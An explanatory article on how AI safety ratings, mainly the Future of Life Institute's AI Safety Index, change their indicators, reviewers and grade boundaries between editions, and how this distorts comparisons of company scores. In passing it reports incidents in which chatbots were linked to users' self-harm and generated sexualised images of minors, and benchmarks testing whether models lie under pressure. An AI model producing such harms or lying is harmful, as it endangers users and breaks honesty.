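# Keeping AI safety ratings comparable when the rating scheme changes

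## What AI safety ratings measure and how they are built

An AI safety rating is a published score or letter grade for how well an AI company, AI model or country deals with the risks of AI. Research groups and nonprofits have issued such ratings since at least 2023. Most ratings come out in successive editions, and readers compare each edition with the one before. These comparisons can mislead because the groups also revise their ratings. They add questions, replace reviewers, accept new kinds of evidence or move the grade boundaries.

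OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, received a C+ with a score of 2.31 in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Seven months later, the scorecard in the summer edition (2026) gave it a C with a score of 2.28 and a downward arrow. Reviewers faulted OpenAI for loosening commitments in its safety framework, but the institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, had also added two questions and changed part of its panel. Readers cannot tell from the scorecard which of these changes lowered the grade. The text of the 2026 report gives a C+ for the same 2.28, so the report is inconsistent about whether the grade fell.

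### From evidence to grade

FLI turns a company's conduct into a letter grade in five steps, which can be followed using a single indicator, the smallest item assessed in a rating. The indicator "whistleblowing policy transparency" measures whether outsiders can read the rules under which a company's employees may report safety problems.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute first collect evidence by searching company documents, research papers, test results and press reports up to a closing date, 3 June for the 2026 edition, and by surveying each company. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey. For whistleblowing transparency, staff count only material that anyone can open without paying or logging in. They look for a document that explains which concerns employees may report, whom the policy protects, which channels exist, who oversees them, and what the company promises about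 investigations and retaliation. In November 2025 they found no such document at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic told them in the survey that it planned to share more, and by June 2026 it had published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework.

FLI describes three tiers for this indicator: no transparency, fragments in public, and a full policy in public. Within the top tier, it singles out policies that do not rely on inaccessible internal documents, and companies that publish figures on the reports they receive and their outcomes. Anthropic had already listed its reporting channels on a public web page, so it seems to have moved from fragments to a full policy. This is an inference, because FLI does not publish a tier for each company. It presents the evidence in a grading sheet and leaves the conclusion to the reviewers.

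The reviewers then combine indicators into a domain, a group of indicators that receives its own score. The Governance and Accountability domain covers whistleblowing transparency, the company's legal structure, the quality of its whistleblowing policy and its record in treating employees who speak up. Each reviewer reads the evidence on all four and gives the company one letter grade for the whole domain. In the 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) supplied a short grading scale, from A for clear and enforceable accountability to F for no credible framework. The scale does not set weights for the indicators, so one reviewer may treat an unpublished policy as decisive while another looks mainly at how the company has behaved. FLI averages the reviewers' grades into the domain score. Anthropic's governance grade rose from B- to B between the two editions, but outsiders cannot tell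 how much the new policy contributed because FLI keeps individual grades confidential.

The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. If reviewers weighed the four governance indicators equally, whistleblowing transparency would account for one twenty-fourth of the overall score, or about 4 per cent. Taking the letter grades at face value, Anthropic's step from B- to B adds 0.3 points to its domain score and 0.05 points to its overall score. Anthropic's overall score still fell from 2.67 to 2.66, because lower grades in Risk Assessment and Information Sharing offset its gains in the other four domains.

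The last step converts the overall score into a letter grade. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) takes the minimum score for each letter from US grade point averages: 2.0 for a C, 2.3 for a C+ and 2.7 for a B-. Its scorecards are consistent with giving each company the highest letter whose minimum it reaches, so OpenAI's 2.28 gets a C, 0.02 short of a C+. In the summer edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI got a C with 2.10. It then rose to a C+ before falling back to a C, although it kept most of the gain in its score.

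All the machinery in these steps together (indicators, rules of evidence, reviewers, weights and grade boundaries) makes up the rating's scheme.

### Five ratings

Other organisations build the steps differently. Some replace the reviewers' discretion with fixed weights, and one replaces documents with tests.

The AI Safety Index rates leading AI companies about twice a year and reached its fourth edition in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes the evidence but no score for most of the index's 37 indicators. The quality of whistleblowing policies is an exception, where FLI itself scores 29 sub-items from 0 to 10 and publishes every score.

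Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), MIT and Princeton produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). It rates developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose, which is related to safety but distinct from it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third yearly edition, rates 13 companies on 100 indicators and reports results for each indicator.

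SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks that describe how companies will identify and contain catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies and gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion. SaferAI also maintains its ratings online and updated them in October 2025 and July 2026.

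The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) rates countries, and its 2026 edition is the second. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes 38 indicators that cover government policy, civil society involvement and background conditions such as the rule of law. The index then subtracts a penalty if a government itself uses AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. The methodology explains in full how evidence is turned into indicator scores and then into a country score.

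MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, tests models directly by sending them prompts and grading the safety of their answers. It issues numbered versions of its benchmark rather than dated editions. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) presented a trial version with 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories. They released the prompts, anonymised the models and warned readers not to use the version to assess any system's safety, so only its method is relevant here.

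### What a change in score contains

The difference between a company's scores in two editions is the sum of real change, scheme effect and noise. Real change comes from what the company did differently. The scheme effect comes from revisions to the rating, such as a new indicator or a stricter panel. Noise is the variation that would remain if the same people applied the same scheme to the same company twice, for example because a reviewer hesitates between two letter grades or a researcher misses a document that a colleague would have found.

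A change in a company's score combines real changes in safety, changes in the rating scheme and chance, but only the total is published. In an invented example, a company's improvements add 0.2 points, a stricter panel subtracts 0.4 and chance subtracts another 0.1. The published score falls by 0.3 even though the company became safer. An unchanged score can also mislead, since real progress and a harsher scheme may have offset each other.

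Noise in reviewers' grades can be large enough to change a company's letter grade. For its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute accepted a domain score once three reviewers had submitted grades. If one of the three gives a B where they might have given a C, the domain score rises by a third of a point and the overall score by about 0.06, nearly twice the drop that took OpenAI from a C+ to a C.

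### Disclosure and safety

A company's rating can also change when its safety practices have not, because most raters rely mainly on public evidence. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that FLI's grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. FLI concedes that this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice. The first limitation Stelling and colleagues list is that a company's written commitments may not match its conduct. A company's rating can therefore rise when it publishes what it already does and fall when it stops disclosing.

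Meta's whistleblowing scores show how hard it is to tell better practice from better disclosure. Meta did not answer the Future of Life Institute (FLI) survey for the winter 2025 edition but did in 2026. FLI gives zero points where it has no information, and Meta's average across the 29 sub-items rose from 2.2 to 4.7. Some of that rise may reflect better protection, since Meta told FLI that it was developing new procedures for reporting AI risks. But in 2025 Meta's code of conduct already referred to a whistleblower policy that outsiders could not retrieve. Meta's score for training employees and managers rose from 0 to 10, which may mean that it started a training programme between the editions or only that it reported one for the first time.

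A score can also fall when the evidence behind it changes. In 2025 Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for protecting employees who turn to the press after other channels fail. In 2026 it scored 0. FLI had relied heavily on Anthropic's survey answers in the earlier edition, while the 2026 table lists the newly public policy as the source. Anthropic may have narrowed the protection, or the published text may just not mention it. Readers can't tell which from the score, because a policy that doesn't mention the protection gets the same zero as one that refuses it. Anthropic became more open, and it gained on one indicator but lost points on part of another.

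How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The FMTI and FLI's indicator on whistleblowing transparency measure disclosure, so more disclosure is a real improvement. It is a mistake, however, to treat an overall score that mixes disclosure with practice as a measure of safety. MLCommons' approach avoids this problem because a model's answers to prompts do not depend on what its developer publishes, but those answers cannot show whether an engineer who reports a hazard will keep her job.

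### Three questions for a score

A reader may use safety ratings to see which companies rank higher now, whether one company has improved, or whether the industry as a whole has improved. Changing the rating scheme makes both claims of improvement much less reliable, but it affects the current ranking far less.

Ranking companies requires scores from only one edition, in which all companies face the same indicators, closing date and panel. If the reviewers become stricter by 0.2 points for everyone, the ranking stays the same. But a revision can change the ranking if it affects companies unequally. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) introduced an indicator on military uses of AI in 2026, and by its own account the reviewers explicitly weighed military engagements only for Anthropic. Scores within one edition are also noisy. Z.ai ranked fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87, but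 the gap is too small to be meaningful.

Judging whether a company has improved means comparing its scores from two editions, so the difference includes the full scheme effect. The stricter panel, which did not change the ranking, makes every company look 0.2 points worse than before. Comparing ranks across editions partly solves this, because a uniform shift in scores leaves ranks unchanged. But ranks can also mislead when companies' scores are close. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in 2026, but only 0.07 points had separated those two places in the previous edition.

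Averaging scores over many companies reduces noise, which tends to push some scores up and others down, but it does not remove the effect of a scheme change, which often pushes most scores the same way. The industry question may therefore not be the safest of the three. For instance, the FMTI's mean score fell by 17 points in 2025, in the first edition in which Stanford CRFM had changed the indicators.

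The average score also depends on which companies are rated. The average overall score in FLI's index fell from 1.56 in winter 2025 to 1.27 in summer 2026, a drop of 0.28 before rounding. Mistral, a French developer, entered the index in 2026 in last place with 0.33. Without Mistral, the 2026 average is 1.39 and the drop is 0.16, so its addition accounts for over two fifths of the apparent decline.

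## Finding out what changed between two editions

Before crediting or blaming a company for a new score, a reader needs to know what the rater changed. The rater's summary of changes is a starting point, but it can contain mistakes and omissions. It is safer to compare the methodology sections of both editions and make a new list of changes.

An analyst starts the list of changes by recording every indicator from both editions, with its domain and definition, and marking it as kept, reworded, moved, removed or new. The analyst then compares the weights, the evidence that counts, the closing date, the treatment of missing evidence, the reviewers, the grade boundaries and the companies covered, and notes next to each change which companies it could help or hurt, because a revision that raises one company's rating may lower another's.

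In the winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that it had kept 32 of the 34 indicators from the summer edition, but that edition had only 33. FLI removed two of these, then added three indicators on voluntary pledges and a set of benchmarks that counts as one indicator, which gives the published total of 35. The miscount is harmless, but FLI also didn't mention that it had reworded an indicator on lobbying and moved it to another domain, which affects scores. Readers can discover this change only by comparing the two lists of indicators.

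### The FLI index since 2024

The index first appeared in December 2024, and the second edition, published in summer 2025, only partly describes what changed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) named DeepSeek as the one new company among seven, so the first edition probably covered six. One new reviewer replaced Yoshua Bengio and another member paused her work, which suggests that the earlier panel had seven members. FLI also shortened its company survey and described its indicators as "updated and improved", but its methodology section doesn't list the changes or give the earlier number of indicators. Anyone who wants to use the December 2024 scores would have to compile that list from the original report. Until someone does, it is safer to assume a break in series, meaning that scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

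In late August 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed the July 2026 edition as its latest. The last winter edition came out in December, so the next one will probably appear around December 2026. That leaves three editions to compare.

| Part of the scheme | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 8 (Alibaba Cloud joins) | 9 (Mistral joins) |
| Indicators in total | 33 | 35 | 37 |
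| Risk Assessment | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Current Harms | 8 | 7 (loses two robustness tests, gains Center for AI Safety benchmarks) | 9 (gains incidents and military use) |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Governance and Accountability | 5 | 4 (loses lobbying) | 4 |
| Information Sharing | 6 | 10 (gains three pledges and policy engagement) | 10 |
| Weights | Equal for domains, free for indicators | Same | Same |
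| Closing date for evidence | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Survey answers | 3 of 7 companies | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
| Legal background for reviewers | Notes on Chinese rules | Fuller section on China, EU code of practice | US state laws as well |
| Minimum number of grades per domain | None stated | 3 | None stated |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Grade boundaries | US grade points | Same | Same |
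| Published results for each domain | Grade and score | Grade and score | Grade only |

### Which way each change can push scores

Adding an indicator moves each company's score towards its result on that indicator, so companies that already do well on it gain without doing anything new. The pledges that FLI added in winter 2025 included the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies that signed at the summit could not earn credit for it under a separate indicator until December 2025. Another new indicator records whether a company has endorsed FLI's own call, issued in October 2025, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company that disagrees with FLI on this policy may therefore score lower, whatever its other safety practices.

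Removing an indicator helps the companies that did badly on it. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) singled out DeepSeek for high failure rates in adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. FLI then dropped two adversarial tests, and DeepSeek's Current Harms score rose from 0.85 to 1.67, even though its flagship model was R1 in both editions. The dropped tests are a plausible cause, but others include the winter reviewers' praise for Chinese companies' compliance with a 2025 national standard that requires labels on AI-generated content.

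Adding indicators to a domain leaves less weight for each one, and moving an indicator to another domain can change its weight too. When the rater sets explicit weights, a reader can calculate the effect. FLI has never fixed weights within a domain, so reviewers may shift their emphasis between editions even if the written scheme stays the same.

Changes in the evidence can raise or lower scores. A later closing date lets in both new safeguards and new scandals. Extra background can also change how reviewers read the same facts. In the winter 2025 edition, FLI gave reviewers a section on Chinese regulation in each domain to correct for bias against companies that follow binding rules instead of publishing voluntary promises. DeepSeek's score for Information Sharing rose from 0 to 1.74 in that edition, and reviewers acknowledged that Chinese rules make incident reporting mandatory. The same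 edition listed relevant commitments from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This may have lowered scores by giving reviewers a more demanding standard, although FLI told them not to treat the code as an official grading guide.

The evidence behind a domain can change even when the number of indicators doesn't. Safety Frameworks has had four indicators in all three editions. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) imported SaferAI's assessment of the companies' frameworks. In the winter FLI said only that it drew on SaferAI's indicator set, and in 2026 it also used evidence that SaferAI supplied. FLI's reviewers set the grades each time, but their material may not have been equally detailed or critical.

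How a rating treats missing evidence matters most for companies that disclose little. FLI's whistleblowing scores give a zero for missing information, which counts against these companies. FLI's winter 2025 indicator on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, favours them instead. It covers whether companies allow fine-tuning and whether they release model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because users who can retrain a model may be able to remove its safeguards. If a company publishes nothing on the subject, FLI assumes that outsiders have no access.

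Reviewers can also change how they treat missing evidence without any new rule. DeepSeek had no published safety framework in either 2025 edition, but its score in that domain rose from 0 to 0.55. Z.ai, previously called Zhipu AI, had none either and rose from 0 to 0.88. Reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for investing in a safety team, but FLI does not explain DeepSeek's gain.

New reviewers may be stricter or more lenient than their predecessors, and you can't tell which from a list of names. The list is still worth checking, because in its 2026 account of the panel FLI thanks the one newcomer but doesn't mention that two members had left. New grade boundaries would change the letter grades but not the scores. FLI has kept its boundaries. Adding companies changes averages and ranks. Both companies FLI has added since summer 2025 entered in last place, and Mistral joined in the first edition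 for which FLI required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

### OpenAI's fall in Current Harms

In summer 2025, OpenAI had the highest Current Harms score of the seven companies, 3.0 (a B). In the winter, its score fell to 1.77 (a C-), below those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

FLI had changed the tests in between. It dropped a challenge by the UK AI Security Institute, in which participants attacked AI agents, and a Cisco study of automated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Both were one-off exercises that the Future of Life Institute could not repeat on newer models. In their place it adopted six benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. These measure, for example, whether a model lies under pressure, refuses dangerous virology questions and overstates its confidence. One of the six also involves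 attacks on agents, so adversarial testing did not disappear, but it shrank from two whole indicators to a sixth of one. (Another benchmark, which FLI used in both editions, contains some jailbreak tests as well.)

FLI gave a different reason for the lower scores. Its press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), attributed a considerable drop in Current Harms scores "in no small part" to recent incidents involving ChatGPT. Reviewers urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users and to act less adversarially towards alleged victims.

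This explanation is plausible, but it does not match the published scheme. The winter grading sheet for Current Harms had seven indicators, none of which covered incidents: four sets of benchmarks, protection against harmful fine-tuning, watermarking and user privacy. Reviewers seem to have graded OpenAI partly on something outside this list. They did not necessarily break any rule, because they could use their own knowledge and the grading scale referred broadly to safety failures and serious harms.

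The benchmark results support this reading. OpenAI's domain score was 0.33 below Google DeepMind's, even though OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro on three of the four benchmark sets. GPT-5 scored 0.98 against 0.91 on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark and 0.93 against 0.74 on HELM AIR, and it averaged 51.8 against 67.8 on the Center for AI Safety benchmarks, where lower is better. It trailed on TrustLLM, by 0.60 to 0.63. Google DeepMind's clear advantage in watermarking may account for part of the gap in domain scores.

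The change of tests cannot explain all of OpenAI's 1.23-point drop unless reviewers gave the two dropped tests much more than an equal share of the weight, which FLI's rules allow. This rough calculation assumes that all indicators counted equally and that the domain score was their average. OpenAI's 3.0 over eight indicators then means a total of 24 points. If it had received an A+, worth 4.3, on both dropped tests, the other six indicators would have contributed 15.4 points. An F on the new benchmarks would then have made its winter score 15.4 divided by 7, or 2.2, a fall of 0.8 points. OpenAI came second of eight companies on the new benchmarks, so a B there is more realistic, and the fall would then be under 0.4.

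The other companies' scores in Current Harms provide a second check. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta also lost points, while Z.ai stayed level and DeepSeek gained. These six, the only other companies in both editions, fell by 0.2 points on average. OpenAI lost about one point more than that, which fits the explanation that the ChatGPT incidents hurt its score. It also fits the explanation that the change of tests lowered the score, because in the summer reviewers had praised OpenAI and Anthropic for making their models more robust. The ChatGPT incidents cannot explain why xAI fell from 1.5 to 0.57, or why Anthropic lost points after it began training on user conversations by default.

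At the same time, GPT-5 also replaced o3 as the OpenAI model under review, two reviewers joined the panel, and the winter evidence included two smaller OpenAI models with freely available weights and no tamper-resistant safeguards. The incidents were probably a major cause of the fall, but the published data do not show whether they account for most of it.

### The lobbying indicator

In the summer 2025 edition, the Governance and Accountability domain had five indicators. One of them, "Lobbying on AI Safety Regulations", covered lobbying and public advocacy that influence AI safety laws. The winter edition no longer had this indicator, but it had a new one under Information Sharing called "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations". The new definition lists public statements, consultations, testimony and membership of regulatory coalitions. The subject is much the same, but the new wording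 gives more prominence to ordinary participation in policymaking.

The move changes the indicator's effective weight, the share of the overall score that depends on it. If domains count equally and indicators count equally within each domain, an indicator's effective weight is 1 divided by the product of the number of domains and the number of indicators in its domain. Lobbying's effective weight would then have fallen from 1/(6 × 5), or 1/30, in the summer to 1/(6 × 10), or 1/60, in the winter. These figures are only illustrative, because FLI's reviewers weigh indicators as they see fit.

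A hypothetical company with an F on lobbying and a B (3.0) on every other indicator scores 2.4 in Governance, 3.0 in Information Sharing and 2.90 overall under the summer arrangement. Under the winter arrangement, it scores 3.0 in Governance, 2.7 in Information Sharing and 2.95 overall. Its Governance score rises by 0.6 because the lobbying indicator moved to Information Sharing, although the company has done nothing differently. The move also changes the weights of other indicators. Each of the four that stayed in Governance rises from 1/30 of the overall score to 1/24, while each of the six older indicators in Information Sharing falls from 1/36 to 1/60, mostly because FLI also added the pledges there.

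The Governance scores moved in the direction this predicts. In summer 2025, reviewers marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against AI safety laws, the Future of Life Institute reported. In the winter, all three companies' scores rose, OpenAI's from 1.7 to 2.54, Google DeepMind's from 1.0 to 1.80 and Meta's from 0.85 to 1.28. The summer reviewers had looked favourably on Anthropic's partial endorsement of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and on the support it received from xAI's chief executive. Both companies' scores fell in the winter, Anthropic's from 3.7 to 2.82 and xAI's from 1.85 to 1.20.

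Five companies' scores moved in the predicted direction, which is suggestive, but the sizes of the changes fit less well. Suppose Anthropic had an A+ for lobbying in the summer and the same grades for everything else in both editions. For the loss of the lobbying grade to explain the whole fall from 3.7 to 2.82, lobbying would have needed almost 60 per cent of the weight in a domain with five indicators. FLI said that reviewers treated advocacy as a significant factor, but an average weight of 60 per cent across the panel is hard to believe. Some of the fall must have another cause, such as stricter grading of the remaining indicators.

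Anthropic's Governance score fell by 0.88 in the winter edition, but a real decline in its governance does not seem to explain the drop. In the same edition, FLI praised the company for improving its governance by sharing more about its whistleblowing policy and promising to publish it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, had reasons to gain apart from the change in scheme. Reviewers thought OpenAI's new corporate structure had turned out better than they expected, and Google DeepMind described its whistleblowing policy in the survey, which it had not answered in the summer.

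A reader who follows only the Governance score could easily conclude that Anthropic's governance had deteriorated while its rivals' had improved. Looking at Governance and Information Sharing together reduces this risk, because lobbying still counts in one of them. For example, Google DeepMind gained 0.80 in Governance but lost 0.72 in Information Sharing, where reviewers now criticised its opposition to state AI laws. This method is still imperfect, because the three new pledges also affect Information Sharing.

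### Incidents and military use

In summer 2026 FLI added two indicators to Current Harms. "Major Safety Incidents & Response" covers publicly reported cases of serious actual or potential harm and how the company dealt with them. "Military Use of AI" covers what a company supplies to armed forces and the policies and safeguards that govern this work.

With equal weights, the two new indicators make up two ninths of the domain and almost 4 per cent of the overall score. The incident indicator probably lowers scores more often than it raises them, since a company with no reported incidents only avoids a bad mark. It may also lower scores more for companies with many users and close press coverage, because more of their failures become public. In 2026, reviewers cited incidents against several companies, including lawsuits over self-harm and deaths that families link to chatbots, sexualised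 images of minors that xAI's Grok model reportedly generated, and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over child safety.

Meta's grade fell from D+ to D-, but OpenAI's rose from C- to C and Anthropic's from C+ to B-. OpenAI's rise is less surprising if reviewers had already marked it down for the ChatGPT incidents in winter 2025, because the new indicator would then only have listed something they were already counting. The published list of indicators changed in 2026, but the basis for OpenAI's grade had probably begun to change one edition earlier.

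The additions may well belong in a safety rating, but they also change what the domain measures. In summer 2025, a high score in Current Harms mainly meant that a company's model did well on safety tests. In 2026, the score also reflects the company's response to incidents and its policy on military use. The Future of Life Institute still describes the domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", although an incident response is a process and a policy on military use is a commitment.

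### Are the indicators "largely stable"?

In the 2026 edition, FLI writes that it keeps its indicators "largely stable" across editions and can therefore track how each company's practices evolve. By a simple count, this is fair. All 35 indicators from winter 2025 reappear among the 37 in summer 2026. Of those 37, 30 were in the same domain in summer 2025, one was in a different domain, and six have been added since.

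The changes are concentrated in two domains. Three of the nine indicators in Current Harms and four of the ten in Information Sharing are new or have moved from another domain since summer 2025. Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety have kept all their indicators, and Governance has lost one. A company's summer 2025 and summer 2026 scores are therefore more comparable in Risk Assessment than in Current Harms. With equal weights, about 88 per cent of the 2026 overall score comes from indicators that were in the same domain in summer 2025.

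Whether keeping 35 of 37 indicators makes the scheme stable enough depends on the size of the change being interpreted. If a company scored one full letter grade lower on the two indicators added in 2026 than on the rest of Current Harms, its overall score would fall by 0.037 points under equal weights. OpenAI's overall score fell by 0.03 between winter 2025 and summer 2026, so the scheme is not stable enough to interpret a change that small. Meta's rise of 0.22 over the same period is too large for the two new indicators alone to explain under equal weights, and Meta's grade for Current Harms, the category that contains them, went down.

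FLI's claim also refers only to indicators. The panel, the legal background, the survey and the selection of companies all changed between winter 2025 and summer 2026. For instance, FLI added survey questions about financial and governance ties between companies and their outside evaluators. A company that reported the same external tests in both editions might get less credit for them in the second, because reviewers could see who had paid for the work.

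### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can use FLI's published evidence to check whether a benchmark result or a policy changed. Without indicator scores or individual reviewers' grades, they cannot see how reviewers turned that evidence into a domain grade. FLI's reports do not identify which reviewers graded which domain, so readers cannot tell whether the two people who joined in winter 2025 had any part in OpenAI's Current Harms grade.

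Both 2025 editions of the report gave each company a numerical score for every domain, but the 2026 edition gives only letter grades. Google DeepMind, for example, got a C in Current Harms in both winter 2025 and summer 2026. The winter C stood for a score of 2.10, but the summer C could stand for a slightly higher or lower one.

Publishing a score for each indicator would solve part of the problem. Stanford CRFM and Stelling and colleagues do this, so readers can compare only the matched indicators, those that mean the same thing in both editions. For OpenAI's Current Harms score, indicator scores would separate the effect of the new benchmarks from the change on the six indicators that FLI kept. They would not fully isolate the effect of the ChatGPT incidents, because the winter 2025 scheme had no indicator under which reviewers could record those incidents.

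## What is lost when a score becomes a letter grade

In its 2026 scorecard, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) put a downward arrow next to OpenAI, whose overall score had fallen by 0.03 points since winter 2025. It put no arrow next to Google DeepMind, which had lost 0.07 points, or Alibaba Cloud, which had lost 0.11. For all eight companies that appear in both editions, the arrow matches the change in the letter grade, and the letter changes only when a score crosses a grade boundary.

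| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | None |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Down |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | None |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | Up |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | None |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | Down |
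| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Down |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 (F) | | |

FLI's grade boundaries are 4.3 (A+), 4.0 (A), 3.7 (A-), 3.3 (B+), 3.0 (B), 2.7 (B-), 2.3 (C+), 2.0 (C), 1.7 (C-), 1.3 (D+), 1.0 (D) and 0.7 (D-), and anything lower is an F. All 17 scores in the table match their grades if a company gets the highest grade whose boundary it reaches. Rounding to the nearest grade would give the wrong result for nine of them. Rounding would explain why the text of the 2026 report gives OpenAI a C+, but it would also turn Anthropic's C+ into a B- in both editions.

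### How often a small change shows

Under this rule, most grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points wide. Suppose a reader knows a company's letter but not its score, and the score is equally likely to lie anywhere in the grade. If the grade is w points wide and the score falls by a smaller amount d, the letter changes only if the score started less than d above the lower boundary. The probability of this is d/w. It is the same for a rise of d, which changes the letter only if the score started less than d below the upper boundary.

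Google DeepMind started with a C, which covers a range of 0.3 points. A fall of 0.07 points had a 23 per cent chance (0.07/0.3) of changing the letter. If the letter had changed, the fall would have looked like a full step of 0.3 points, more than four times its real size. Otherwise, the grade would have shown no change.

OpenAI started with a C+, a grade that spans 0.4 points, so its fall of 0.03 had only a 7.5 per cent chance of changing the grade. The grade still changed because OpenAI's winter score was just 0.01 above the boundary.

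These errors tend to cancel out across many companies. If neighbouring grades are equally wide, a score change of d moves the letter value by w with probability d/w, so the average change is d, which is correct. For a single company, the standard deviation of the change in letter value is √(d(w − d)). If the score falls by 0.07 and grades are 0.3 wide, this is 0.13, nearly twice the fall.

Wider grades don't solve the problem. If FLI dropped the pluses and minuses and used whole letters one point apart, a fall of 0.07 would change the letter only 7 per cent of the time, but when it did, it would look like a fall of a whole point. Narrower grades make changes of letter smaller and more frequent, and very narrow grades would become scores again.

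F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, the widest range of any grade in use. A company with an F that gains 0.07 points has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a D-, and one whose score falls stays at F. In 2026, xAI scored 0.65 and Mistral 0.33, and both got an F. Near the top of the table, a gap of 0.38 put Anthropic and OpenAI in different grades. Letter grades are therefore least informative about the companies with the most room to improve. DeepSeek, for instance, gained 0.55 points in Safety Frameworks during 2025, but its grade stayed at F.

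Other ratings use fewer grades. MLCommons, which tests models directly, calculates the percentage of a model's responses that are unsafe and then assigns one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. *AILuminate* (2025) explains that the four grades below Excellent depend on how that percentage compares with a reference system's. A model's grade could therefore change if MLCommons chose a different reference system, even if the model gave the same answers.

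### Rebuilding a score from six letters

Readers who have only letters may try to recover the overall score by averaging the six domain grades. Six letters contain more information than one, and averaging might reduce the rounding error. FLI published the overall scores for both editions, so this method can be checked.

In winter 2025, Google DeepMind's domain grades were C+, C, C+, D, C- and C. If each grade is given the value of its lower boundary, they add up to 2.3 + 2.0 + 2.3 + 1.0 + 1.7 + 2.0 = 11.3 and average 1.88. In summer 2026, the grades were C+, C, C, D, C- and B-, which add up to 11.7 and average 1.95. Google DeepMind appears to have gained 0.07 points by this calculation, but its published score fell by 0.07.

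Anthropic's score calculated from its domain grades rose from 2.50 in the winter to 2.55 in the summer, although its published score fell from 2.67 to 2.66. The same calculation gives the following results for all eight companies, with changes calculated before rounding.

| Company | Rebuilt, winter 2025 | Rebuilt, summer 2026 | Rebuilt change | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.50 | 2.55 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
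| OpenAI | 2.22 | 2.10 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.88 | 1.95 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 0.88 | 1.05 | +0.17 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 0.95 | 0.57 | −0.38 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.82 | 0.68 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 0.88 | 0.45 | −0.43 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.83 | 0.23 | −0.60 | −0.55 |

The rebuilt change differs from the published one by 0.08 points on average. That error is tolerable for DeepSeek, whose score fell by over half a point, but it makes the rebuilt change useless for the three leading companies, none of whose scores moved by more than 0.07.

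The method goes wrong because the lower boundary leaves out whatever a company scored above it, and this amount varies between editions. Google DeepMind's rebuilt score was 0.20 below its published score in the winter but only 0.06 below it in the summer, so the rebuilt score rose by 0.07 when the published score fell by 0.07. Its grade for Information Sharing rose by two letters and its grade for Safety Frameworks fell by one. The other four letters stayed the same, although some of the scores behind them must have fallen.

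Using the middle of each grade brings most rebuilt scores closer to the published ones. Anthropic's rebuilt winter score, for instance, is exactly 2.67. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind still appear to gain about 0.06 points. The letters limit how much a score can have changed, but those limits are too wide to show whether a small change was a gain or a loss.

### Good enough for ranking

Statisticians have long studied how much information is lost when measurements are put into groups. *Note on Grouping* (Cox, 1957) examines how to choose a few groups that keep as much information as possible, and gives recommendations for data that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

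One way to measure the loss is to replace every value with the average of its group and calculate how much of the original variance (the average squared distance from the mean) remains. If a bell curve is split at the mean, the averages of the two halves lie 0.80 standard deviations above and below it, so 0.80 squared, or 64 per cent, of the variance remains. With the best boundaries, three groups keep 81 per cent and five keep 92 per cent. For five groups, those boundaries lie 0.38 and 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

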